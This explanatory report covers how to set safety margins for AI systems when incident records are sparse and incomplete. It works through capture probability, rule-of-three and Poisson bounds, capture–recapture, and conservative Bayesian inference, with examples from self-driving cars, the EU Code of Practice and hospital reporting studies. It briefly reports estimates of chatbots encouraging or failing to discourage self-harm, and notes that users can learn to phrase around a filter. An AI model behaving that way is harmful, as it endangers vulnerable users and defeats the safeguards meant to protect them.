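# Setting safety margins for AI systems from sparse, manually recorded incident data

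## Incident records, failure rates and safety margins

Developers, regulators and outside evaluators often have to judge the safety of an AI system from a short list of failures that somebody happened to notice and write down. Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot has handled a million sessions, and the company has recorded two cases in which it gave dangerous advice. The failure rate is two in a million only if that list is complete. If customers noticed and reported only one dangerous answer in a hundred, the chatbot gave about two hundred of them.

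The difficulty is common because incident reporting is mandatory for few AI systems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the reporting laws in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and concluded that, as of May 2026, none of them covered most AI deployments worldwide. Evaluators of those systems have to rely on whatever users, journalists and staff chose to write down.

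### What to count, and out of how many

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. This is an incident if the customer mixes them and falls ill, and a near miss if the customer recognizes the danger and ignores the advice. An evaluator may count incidents, near misses or both as failures, but has to decide which before counting.

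Record-keepers define "incident" differently, and two lists can differ in length for that reason alone. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident unless it burns a crew member, which makes it an accident. Aviation's "incident" is therefore close to what AI evaluators call a near miss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has no fixed definition. Its editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

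Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, and it forms the denominator of a failure rate. For automated vehicles, the usual unit is the mile driven, which companies can measure. The choice is less obvious in other fields. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three options for AI in hospitals: every output the software generates, every documented decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patient stays, 4,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs, AI errors harmed four patients. The failure rate is one in 250 stays, one in 1,000 decisions or one in 50,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but a vendor would presumably prefer to report the last because it is the lowest.

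The chatbot's "session" has the same weakness. One session may be a single question about opening hours and another an hour of medical questions, and only the second gives the chatbot much chance to cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues propose fixing such choices in advance with a standard question: among these subjects, in this situation, how many events of this kind occurred in this period? For the chatbot, the question might be how many of this year's sessions in which a customer asked about product safety contained dangerous advice. Counting only those sessions may reduce the exposure from a million sessions to thirty thousand, in which case the same two failures give a higher failure rate.

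### From failures to records

The true rate is the number of failures that occurred, divided by exposure. The recorded rate is the number that somebody wrote down, divided by the same exposure. Between them stands the capture probability, the chance that a failure which occurred ends up in the record. A simple identity ties these quantities together:

**recorded count = exposure × true rate × capture probability**

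The number of recorded failures equals the number of actual failures multiplied by the capture probability. This is exact if the capture probability is the share of failures that were recorded. If it is each failure's chance of being recorded, the product is the average count, and any one year's count will vary around it. Dividing both sides by exposure shows that the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the capture probability, so the two rates can be equal only when every failure is recorded.

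The chatbot's evaluator knows that two failures were recorded in a million sessions, but doesn't know the true failure rate or what fraction of failures were recorded. The record fits a true rate of 2 per million if every failure was recorded, 20 per million if one in ten was, or 200 per million if one in a hundred was. Studying the two entries more closely won't show which rate is correct. The evaluator needs outside evidence of how many failures the list misses, for instance from searching a random sample of sessions by a fixed rule.

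The identity also assumes that each entry on the list records a different real failure. Duplicates and false alarms inflate the count, so an evaluator has to remove them first. The remaining count is a lower bound on the number of failures that occurred.

Changes over time raise the same problem. Santoro points out that if the number of reported AI harms doubles in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or companies may have deployed twice as much AI. The table applies this to the chatbot, starting from a year with two recorded failures.

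| What changed | Sessions | True rate per million | Failures that occurred | Capture probability | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 20 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| More failures per session | 1 million | 40 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| More use | 2 million | 20 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Better reporting | 1 million | 20 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| More use and better reporting, but fewer failures per session | 2 million | 10 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

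In the last row, the chatbot's true failure rate per session has halved, but its recorded failures have doubled. If the true rate instead doubles and the capture probability halves, the count stays at two, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

A pattern like the one in the last row may have occurred with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Failures rose by two thirds, but the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because they extrapolate OpenAI's published numbers for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market. The paper's uncertainty model also gave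 only 59% weight to the interpretation that use was growing while harm per use was not. A search of the AI Incident Database for the same question found only two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, compared with the estimated 2.4 million failures.

Comparing recorded incident rates between periods partly avoids this problem. If the capture probability stays constant, it cancels out, so a doubled recorded rate means a doubled true rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers. But this is a strong assumption, since a single widely reported lawsuit can prompt many people to come forward who would otherwise have kept quiet. Even where the assumption holds, an evaluator needs the absolute rate, not just the trend, to judge whether the chatbot is safe enough.

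### How a failure reaches the record

Capture probability depends mostly on who has to do what before an entry exists.

A user complaint arises when someone recognises the failure, blames the system for it and writes to the company. A news story appears only if a journalist hears of the case and an editor thinks readers will care. A company must make a mandatory filing with an authority once an event passes a legal threshold, which differs from law to law. A test driver supervising an automated vehicle writes a note after taking over the controls or seeing the vehicle misbehave. Software records what the system did in an automated log, whether or not anyone was watching.

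Only the log is recorded without a human first noticing something, which makes it easy to overrate. A log of a million sessions contains the chatbot's dangerous answers, but a person or program still has to find them, and can miss them.

Each reporting route also captures some failures more often than others. Customers who believe a chatbot's bad advice don't complain, so complaints tend to underrepresent the most convincing errors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow, diffuse harm. A single capture probability for a whole system is therefore an average over failures that may differ greatly in how likely they are to be recorded.

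### Safety margins

Engineers have long had to build things using estimates they don't fully trust. An engineer who expects a hoist cable to carry at most one tonne might order one that holds five. The ratio of strength to expected load, here five, is the factor of safety, and the difference between them, here four tonnes, is a margin. The margin allows for wear and for possible overloading, steel that is weaker than certified, and errors in the calculation. As engineers learn more about loads and materials, they can reduce the margin without adding danger.

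The safety margin for an AI system is the gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk, kept to allow for error in the estimate. Suppose the chatbot's evaluator will accept at most 50 dangerous answers per million sessions. Customers report 2 per million, and the evaluator guesses that they report one dangerous answer in ten, so the estimate is 20 per million and the margin is 30. If customers report only one in twenty-five, the true rate is 50 and there is no margin. Chance adds further error, which statisticians allow for by using an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

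A cable manufacturer can load sample cables until they snap to learn how much their strength varies, but AI evaluators seldom have a comparable test of how many failures their records have missed. Unless they try to measure that error, they can't set a margin of the right size for it.

### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

European rules also explicitly call for safety margins. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. It adds further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter on safety and security concerns only a limited number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European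 Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer applies the safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The full text of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its page *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the steps. The developer first identifies the systemic risks, which under the Code always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It then uses model tests, monitoring after release and outside information such as incident databases to estimate how probable and how severe each harm would be. It compares these estimates with acceptance criteria it has written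 itself, normally a set of risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to apply these criteria "incorporating a safety margin".

That margin must be appropriate for the risk, and it must take into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of:

- the sources of the risk, for example when a model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the risk assessment itself, for example when testers fail to draw out all that a model can do, or when similar assessments have proved inaccurate in the past;
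- the safeguards, for example when somebody circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

Incident records bear on all of these. A list of last year's failures describes last year's model. The Code's appendix also counts the number of users among the sources of risk, so the margin should cover growth in exposure as well. Missed failures come under the assessment, although the examples in Measure 4.1 concern inaccurate assessments in general and weak testing, not under-reporting. The mention of past accuracy is the most useful of these examples for an evaluator who works from incident lists. If a later search of the logs found ten times as many failures as last year's list, the margin for this year's list should allow for a similar undercount. A safeguard such as a filter may stop dangerous answers for a year, then stop far fewer once users have learned to phrase their way around it, which makes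 the old failure rate a poor guide to the new one.

The Code gives no figure or formula for the margin. It defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Developers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add its tendencies and risk estimates. For many of these risks, the margin will therefore be a distance in capability. For example, a developer might treat a tier as reached when test scores come near it. A failure rate from incident records fits best where the developer has chosen to include a rate in its criteria.

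If the risk doesn't pass with the margin included, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from proceeding until it has, as necessary, restricted or withdrawn the model, added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If the risk does pass, the developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, a report detailing the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a margin based on user complaints, one such condition would be a redesign that hides the complaint button.

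Developers are also supposed to monitor their models after release. The Code lists user feedback, reporting forms, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logs as possible methods, and warns that information about a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer hears of it. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office told the Code's signatories in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysis of how people use a model, which can feed into the risk assessment. Such usage data could supply the exposure figure that most incident lists lack.

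The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is somewhat too strong for signatories, since the Code obliges them to explain their margins to the AI Office and to keep track of key decisions in case it asks. The objection has more force for everyone else. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an outside evaluator may never learn how wide a margin was or which errors it covered.

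## What few or no recorded failures can prove

An empty incident list can rule out high failure rates if someone would have recorded the failures, but it can't show that a system never fails. The calculation is easiest when every failure is recorded, so it makes sense to start with that case and then adjust for unrecorded failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot has handled n sessions without a dangerous answer, and that each session carries the same small probability p of one, whatever happened in the others. The chance that a single session goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

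**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

**upper bound on p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, if n independent sessions produce no dangerous answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 3/n. A million such sessions give an upper bound of 3 per million, while a tester who runs 300 typical conversations without finding a problem has a bound of only 1 in 100. An evaluator who accepts at most 50 dangerous answers per million sessions needs 60,000 sessions without one.

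The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3 per million, a million sessions would all be clean at most one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 3 per million may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe about the chatbot beforehand.

### A handful of failures

The same reasoning works when the list has a few entries. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events when their average number is m. The upper bound is the average at which so low a count would have had only a 5% chance. For two failures, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of none, one and two, and solves

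**e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05**

which gives m = 6.3. Dividing by exposure turns this into a rate, so two failures in a million sessions give an upper bound of 6.3 per million.

| Failures recorded | 95% upper bound on the average | Bound divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

If the list contains one failure, the true failure rate could be nearly five times the observed rate, and if it contains five, about twice the observed rate. After a single failure, the chatbot would need to have handled nearly 60% more sessions to support the same upper bound as an empty list.

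### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock used this arithmetic to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

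That calculation covers the easiest case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test. To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same hundred cars.

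Common failures are far easier to study. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the hundred cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and the cars could drive that far in two months. The difficulty arises because deaths are rare, so it is smaller for an evaluator of a chatbot that may fail 50 times per million sessions.

The human benchmark is also incomplete. The study cites an estimate that about a quarter of injuries are never reported to police or insurers, and counting them raises the human rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. A fleet that logs every injury and has 90 per 100 million miles would look more dangerous than human drivers if compared with the reported rate, but safer if compared with the estimated total. For a fair comparison, an injury must be as likely to be recorded for the fleet as for human drivers,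 or the rates must be corrected for the difference.

### Correcting for failures that nobody recorded

The bounds so far apply to recorded failures. If each failure has the same chance of reaching the record, independently of the others, recorded failures also follow a Poisson distribution. The list therefore puts a bound on the recorded rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the capture probability. To get a bound on the true rate, the evaluator divides:

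**upper bound on true rate = upper bound on recorded rate ÷ capture probability**

The chatbot had two recorded failures in a million sessions. The upper bound on its failure rate is 6.3 per million if people recorded every failure, 12.6 if they recorded half, and 126 if they recorded one in twenty. With a limit of 50 per million, the chatbot passes in the first two cases but fails in the last, where the bound is more than twice the limit.

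An evaluator can also calculate the minimum share of failures that people must have recorded for the chatbot to pass. Since 6.3 divided by 50 is 0.126, they must have recorded at least about one in eight. Even if the list is empty, the chatbot passes only if people would have recorded at least 6% of failures. Someone can then check whether recording was that complete.

The capture probability is usually an estimate too, so the safe choice is to divide by a lower bound on it. If the evaluator sets both bounds at 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the result is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence. Setting each at 97.5% restores the overall 95%. The figure for two failures then rises from 6.3 to 7.2, and with a capture probability of at least one in twenty, the resulting upper bound rises from 126 to 144 per million.

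### Why a longer count doesn't help

The chatbot's two entries are as consistent with a true rate of 20 failures per million and 10% of failures recorded as with a rate of 200 per million and 1% recorded. Under the Poisson model, any given number of entries has the same probability in both cases, so the count cannot be used to tell them apart.

More data of the same kind doesn't change this, because it reduces statistical error but not the error from an unknown capture probability. After 100 million sessions and 200 recorded failures, the evaluator knows the recorded rate to within about 14%, but still can't tell whether the true rate is 2 or 200 per million.

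Without a lower bound on the share of failures that people record, there is no useful upper bound on the true failure rate. If people might have recorded as few as one failure in 1,000, the two entries are compatible with 6,300 failures per million sessions. At one in 100,000, the figure is 630,000. With no lower bound at all, the entries can't rule out a failure in every session. An evaluator could assign probabilities to different recording rates and calculate an upper bound from them, but the result would depend on those probabilities, and counting more entries could not correct them.

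Apart from chance variation, the true failure rate is at least as high as the recorded rate, so an incident list alone can show that a system fails too often. If 70 genuine, distinct failures are recorded in a million sessions, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 50 per million, however many more went unrecorded. To show that the system fails rarely enough, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the list.

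### Comparing two lists

A second list of incidents can be used to estimate how many went unrecorded, based on how many incidents appear on both lists. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose customers complained about 60 dangerous answers, and the company's support staff independently noted 40, of which 20 were also in the complaints. The staff therefore noted 20 of the 60 failures that customers complained about, or one third. If they noted a third of all failures, their 40 entries are a third of the total, which makes 120:

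**estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120**

The two lists together contain 80 different failures, so 40 of the 120 appear on neither. Customers reported half of the 120, so the evaluator can estimate the total number of failures by dividing the number customers report by a capture probability of 0.5.

All this assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Lists that share sources break this assumption. Suppose the staff learn of many failures by reading the complaints. There are still 120 failures, and the lists have 60 and 40 entries, but the overlap grows to 30. The formula now gives 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80. With 70 different failures on the lists, the evaluator concludes that only 10 are missing, when the true number is 50.

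A dramatic failure tends to end up on both lists and a subtle one on neither, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate even if nobody copies anything. Answers so convincing that nobody recognises them as wrong appear on neither list, so the method estimates only the number of failures that somebody could have noticed. The estimate would be too high if customers who had complained then avoided telling staff about the problem, or if the evaluator failed to see that two differently worded entries described the same event.

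Two lists aren't enough to tell whether any of this has happened. They supply three counts (failures on the first list only, on the second only, and on both), and the method uses all three to estimate the total and the two capture probabilities, leaving none for a check. A third list allows a partial check, but building the second list by searching a random sample of sessions according to a fixed rule is better. Whether a session is sampled then doesn't depend on whether anyone complained, although the search may still miss some failures.

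A more basic problem is that when the lists are short, a single shared failure can change the estimate greatly. If one list has six failures, the other has four, and two appear on both, the estimated total is 12. If only one appears on both, the estimate is 24, and if none do, the formula divides by zero. An evaluator with only a handful of incidents can get a rough warning from this method, but hardly a precise capture probability.

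### The limits set out in 1993

Some systems have to fail so rarely that no feasible amount of observation could confirm that they do, even with perfect records. Two papers made this case in 1993: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

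A common target for software that keeps an airliner in the air is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli examined the apparent ways around this. They concluded that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs would still require far too much testing to establish such low failure rates. Another approach is redundancy, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. A few moderately reliable versions would make an extremely reliable system if they failed independently, but experiments had given reason to doubt that they do. To measure how often versions fail together at such low rates, engineers would need the same enormous tests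 that redundancy was meant to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer with almost no initial opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is then only about one half, and the chance that it will run a million is about one in a thousand. Good development practice and experience with similar programs add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini judged them too weak to justify confidence in a million hours without failure.

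Strigini applied the same view to self-driving cars more than thirty years later. In a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), he said RAND's conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is how far a vehicle has driven without an accident.

### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

The argument is much weaker when the evaluator has other evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evaluator expresses that evidence as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing starts. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail. When the test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the details the evaluator made up.

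Conservative Bayesian inference requires the evaluator to commit to only one or two statements that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the developer met its target". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system after the test. Littlewood helped to introduce the approach in 2011, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars.

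One result from that paper shows how much an evaluator's prior confidence in a car can change the testing it needs. A company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. It designed the car to be a hundred times safer than that, and before road testing the evaluator is 90% confident that it succeeded. The evaluator also accepts that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Assuming that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the evaluator is only 10% confident at the start, the car needs 476 million.

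Both figures follow from a short formula. Among the priors that fit the evaluator's statements, the least favourable one puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the design goal and the remaining 10% on a car just worse than a human driver. A much more dangerous car would be less of a worry, because the test would probably expose it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

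**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

where θ is the initial confidence that the company met its goal, ε is the death rate set as the goal, and p is the human death rate. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. An initial confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, while 95% means 19 to 1. The test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, and 69 million clean miles do that. From an initial 10%, or 1 to 9, the test has to multiply them by 171.

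Most of the final confidence therefore came from the 90% assumed before the car had driven a mile, so that figure needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also use the track record of similarly verified systems and failure-free simulation. This is plausible for a car with such a backup. A chatbot usually has no comparably simple part that would catch every dangerous answer, so its evaluator would find a 90% starting confidence much harder to defend.

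The method also has drawbacks. The evaluator can never claim a death rate better than the design goal, however far the car drives without a death, because nothing in the initial statements supports one. Deaths also increase the mileage needed. After 43 deaths, the car would need about 79 billion miles to demonstrate a rate 20% below the human one, compared with about 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

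Incomplete records increase the amount of testing required, in the same proportion as before. If half of all deaths went unrecorded, the required distance would rise from 69 million miles to about 138 million. Road deaths are rarely missed, so this matters little for them. But if a chatbot's users report only one dangerous answer in twenty, the evaluator would need twenty times as many sessions.

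Records that omit details can mislead even a cautious evaluator. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should carry on or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They calculated how many further clean decisions would restore 95% confidence after a long clean run followed by one failure. An evaluator who knew which type of failure had occurred needed up to a thousand times as many as one who knew only that there had been a failure. In one version of the problem, no number of clean decisions was enough for the evaluator who knew the type.

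The reason is that some initial statements are consistent with a very harsh belief. Suppose the evaluator has grounds to think only that the total failure rate can't be zero. It is then possible that any monitor good enough to pass would never miss a danger and would fail only by intervening needlessly. On that belief, one missed danger proves that the monitor isn't good enough, and no later success can change that. Leaving out the type of failure hides this possibility and makes the monitor look better. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an evaluator who doesn't know the types calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. Their model covers failures that are recorded but poorly described, as is common in one-line incident reports. Failures missing from the record still need the correction for capture.

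### Failures that come in clusters

The calculations above treat each session or mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt this. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make one mistake after another. An error may also corrupt a program's internal state, making the next steps more likely to fail.

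Chatbot failures can cluster in the same way. Suppose the company publishes a product page with a wrong cleaning instruction, and the chatbot repeats it to ten customers before someone corrects the page. A similar mistake later in the year affects another ten. The list now has 20 failures in a million sessions. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 29 per million. But they came from only two independent mistakes, and the bound for two events is 6.3. At ten failures per mistake, the upper bound is 63 per million, above the limit of 50.

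Clustering also weakens a clean record, since a long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an evaluator has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but then falls and eventually approaches zero. This is because an unreliable system can produce very long clean runs if whatever triggers its failures is absent for long periods. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a test with no failures justified less confidence than one with a few. These are worst cases, and an evaluator needn't treat a clean record as bad news, but they show that more observation under the same conditions may not settle whether the system would cope with different ones.

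A practical remedy is to count groups of related cases instead of single cases. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in AI agents that carry out tasks in a user's workspace, derives many test cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates margins of error from 5,000 random samples, each made by drawing 76 tasks, with repeats allowed, and taking all the cases from each task drawn. The number of tasks matters more than the number of cases when cases from one task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, and an agent passed every case, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 4% (3 divided by 76), no matter how many cases were written for each task.

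The mix of cases also matters because machine-learning systems fail much more on some inputs than on others, so a pass rate on tests may differ from the success rate in use (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*). If a chatbot passes 60,000 questions about opening hours, we still don't know how often it fails on questions about cleaning products. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating failure probabilities separately for each kind of situation, which makes such gaps visible. But this divides an already small number of incidents among more categories, so the bound for each category is wider.

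### What an update does to the record

The formulas also assume a constant failure rate, which is a poor assumption for software that changes every few weeks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each new version of a self-driving car therefore needs some road testing of its own.

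If only sessions with the current version count, a chatbot can lose most of its evidence after an update. Suppose the company updates it every month, and nobody recorded a failure in a year of one million sessions. The full year would give an upper bound of 3 failures per million sessions, but the current version has handled only about 83,000 sessions, which raises the bound to 36 per million. If users report only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 72 per million, which is above the limit of 50.

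Throwing away the older record may be too strict, since most updates change little. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of it an evaluator can keep. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, exactly enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

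That last figure results from a difference in the evaluator's initial confidence. The evaluator was initially 90% confident that the old version met a very demanding goal, but is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. No amount of driving by the old version can remove the remaining 20% doubt. Past a certain point, extra clean miles by the old version even increase the testing that the new one needs, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and an exceptionally safe car is easy to make worse.

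## How much human reports miss: evidence from medicine

To measure a capture probability, researchers need two counts of the same failures. One comes from human reports, and the other from systematic detection, which means searching all cases, or a random sample, by a fixed rule. Researchers can get both counts in medicine because hospitals keep a chart for every patient, whether or not anyone thought something had gone wrong. Reviewers can search the charts for harm and then check how much of it the staff reported.

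### Three counts of the same patients

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care. It used a random sample of 795 adult patients from October 2004 at three large US teaching hospitals that had all invested heavily in patient safety.

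The first count came from the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems. The second came from the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated check of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. For the third, trained reviewers read each chart with the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. Because a clue doesn't prove harm, reviewers who find one look further, and a physician makes the final decision.

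| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 90% |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The "ten times" in the title compares chart review with discharge codes. Chart review found nearly ninety times as many events as voluntary reports did. Four reports are too few to estimate the capture probability precisely. If staff reported each event independently, the one-sided 95% bounds are about one in 290 and one in 43.

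At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed all available records for the sampled patients, including those from outside the hospital stay. This allowed Classen and colleagues to estimate each method's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged), counting patients rather than events. Chart review flagged 95% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event and none of the others. The Patient Safety Indicators flagged 6% of the harmed patients. A broader set of codes flagged 47% of them, but also 10% of the unharmed patients. Voluntary reporting flagged no patients, so its sensitivity was zero and its specificity was 100%.

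The three counts in the table add up to 393, so each event appears under only one method. If no two methods found the same event, chart review missed 39 events, including four of the eight in the fatal category. This is possible, since *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* points out that different methods often find different events. But if the table lists each shared event under only one of the methods that found it, staff may have reported more than the four events listed for them. Without the number of shared events, an evaluator can't use capture–recapture to estimate how many events all three methods missed.

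The total also depends on what counts as harm. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in a third of hospital stays, while an older US study with a narrower definition found them in fewer than 4%. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* reports estimates from 3% to 40% for hospital patients. A broad definition can lower the capture probability by adding minor events that staff would never think to report. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, partly funded the Classen study, and all its authors had ties to the institute. An independent comparison is therefore especially useful.

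### A national sample

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made such a comparison in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It randomly sampled 780 of the about a million patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A first screening, partly with a version of the same trigger tool, flagged cases for physicians, who read the charts and identified 302 harm events.

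The office then described each event to the hospital where it happened, asked whether staff had reported it, and requested documents as proof. It received answers for 293 events. Staff had reported 40 of them, which gives a national estimate of 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 18%.

This figure may be higher than Classen's 1% partly because the two studies counted different things as reports. HHS OIG included specialised systems such as infection logs, and 11 of the 40 reported events appeared only in those. Central safety staff usually learned of them later, from periodic summaries. The general reporting systems captured the other 29 events, or 10%. A chatbot company could have the same problem if its support team keeps a list of dangerous answers that its safety team rarely sees.

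The 14% may be too low, because HHS OIG asked about events that were two years old. Some hospitals may have lost the reports or withheld them for fear of being sued. The figure may also be too high, because chart review can't find harm that nobody noted in the chart, and each event it misses makes the reporting system look more complete.

Not every harm event is a failure, since some patients suffer known side effects even when their care is good. Hospital administrators said staff had left 12% of all events unreported because no error was apparent, and another 12% because the harm was an expected outcome or side effect. Excluding both groups raises the reported share only from 14% to about 18%.

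These differences can determine whether a system passes. The chatbot with two recorded failures needed a capture probability of at least one in eight (12.5%) to meet its limit. It would pass at the central estimate of 14% but fail at 10%, the lower end of the interval.

### Unreported drug reactions

Drug regulators also rely on people to notice harm and report it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for adverse drug reactions and checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not reached one.

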